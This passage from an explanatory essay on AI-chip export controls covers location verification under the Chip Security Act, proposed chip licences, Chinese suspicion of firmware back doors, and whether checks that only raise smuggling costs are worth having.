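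In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that exporters track chips and use firmware to stop smuggled ones from working. But to deter governments, they rely mainly on sabotage. They expect countries to disable any rival's AI project that seems close to giving it dominance, a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". A country could sabotage a data centre even if none of its chips were restricted, but it would have to find the project in time, and the attack could start a wider conflict.

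Representative Foster, who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, plans to propose operating licences in 2027. Each advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae, whereas the current bill would only help officials locate a diverted chip. If the United States adopted the plan alone, China would not have accepted the restriction, so its effect on a Chinese government laboratory would depend almost entirely on K and k. Engineers have not shown that the licence check on any existing chip can withstand such a laboratory.

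Ansari expects the strongest mechanisms to take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. He estimates that the exporting countries could lose control of advanced chipmaking between about 2032 and 2036, after which they could no longer make every manufacturer include the mechanisms. He therefore advises governments to fund the research now but not to pass laws that assume it has succeeded.

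### China's suspicion of back doors

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as *back doors*, hidden ways for the United States to get into Chinese systems. Nvidia firmly denied it, according to TRT World.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that a signal check doesn't need a back door or a kill switch. It also doesn't expose the chip's exact address or the data the chip is processing.

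This answers the technical charge better than the political one. Chinese officials would still have to trust firmware written by a company that must obey American law, and an update could add new functions. Their suspicion has some precedent. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which let government agencies listen to encrypted calls if they showed they had authority. It never came into wide use, partly because of privacy concerns, as O'Gara and colleagues recount.

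Ansari thinks many states will reject any system that lets one country switch off their chips. He notes that the IAEA can't remotely disable a member's nuclear facilities. A public design that Chinese engineers could inspect would help, as would licences that several governments had to approve.

Suspicion may also make circumvention easier. A government that fears a back door has a good defensive reason to take American chips apart, and what its engineers learn would also help them defeat a location check. It would then have incurred part of K before deciding to break any restriction.

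### The push towards domestic chips

Opponents of tighter controls argue that restrictions encourage buyers to stop using American chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the Chip Security Act and two other proposals with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts. He adds that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

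The satellite case is a fair warning, but Huawei's growth is weak evidence about location checks, because Congress had not yet required any. Existing export controls probably contributed to that growth, since they kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. China also had its own reasons to invest, and in 2025 it reportedly planned to triple its output of AI chips the following year. The number of chips shipped also doesn't measure their performance. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer in September 2025 that Nvidia's newest chips were still far better than anything China could make.

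Better Chinese chips would reduce v, because a government would gain less by breaking the restriction on American chips. They would also make the restriction less useful to the United States. If the location check drove buyers to Huawei, the United States could end up with fewer violations but less influence over China's computing. Ansari cites a mathematical model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's development and very loose ones let people evade them.

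### Locks that only raise the price

The Business Times reports that supporters of export controls reply that the American lead is worth defending even if enforcement is imperfect. A location check that a government can defeat may still raise costs and risks for the smugglers who supply its chips. Suppose the government has $2 billion to spend, and the check pushes the price of a smuggled chip from $40,000 to $45,000. The government can then buy about 44,000 chips instead of 50,000. It gets 11% less computing power, even though nobody has deterred it from breaking the law.

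An imperfect lock can do harm if officials overestimate it. They might approve exports to riskier buyers because each chip reports its location, even though a capable buyer could falsify the report. Ansari warns that a false sense of security could also delay work on stronger mechanisms. Commerce could reduce this danger by testing the checks against skilled attackers before relaxing any other control, and by continuing to inspect the buyers most likely to be working for a government.
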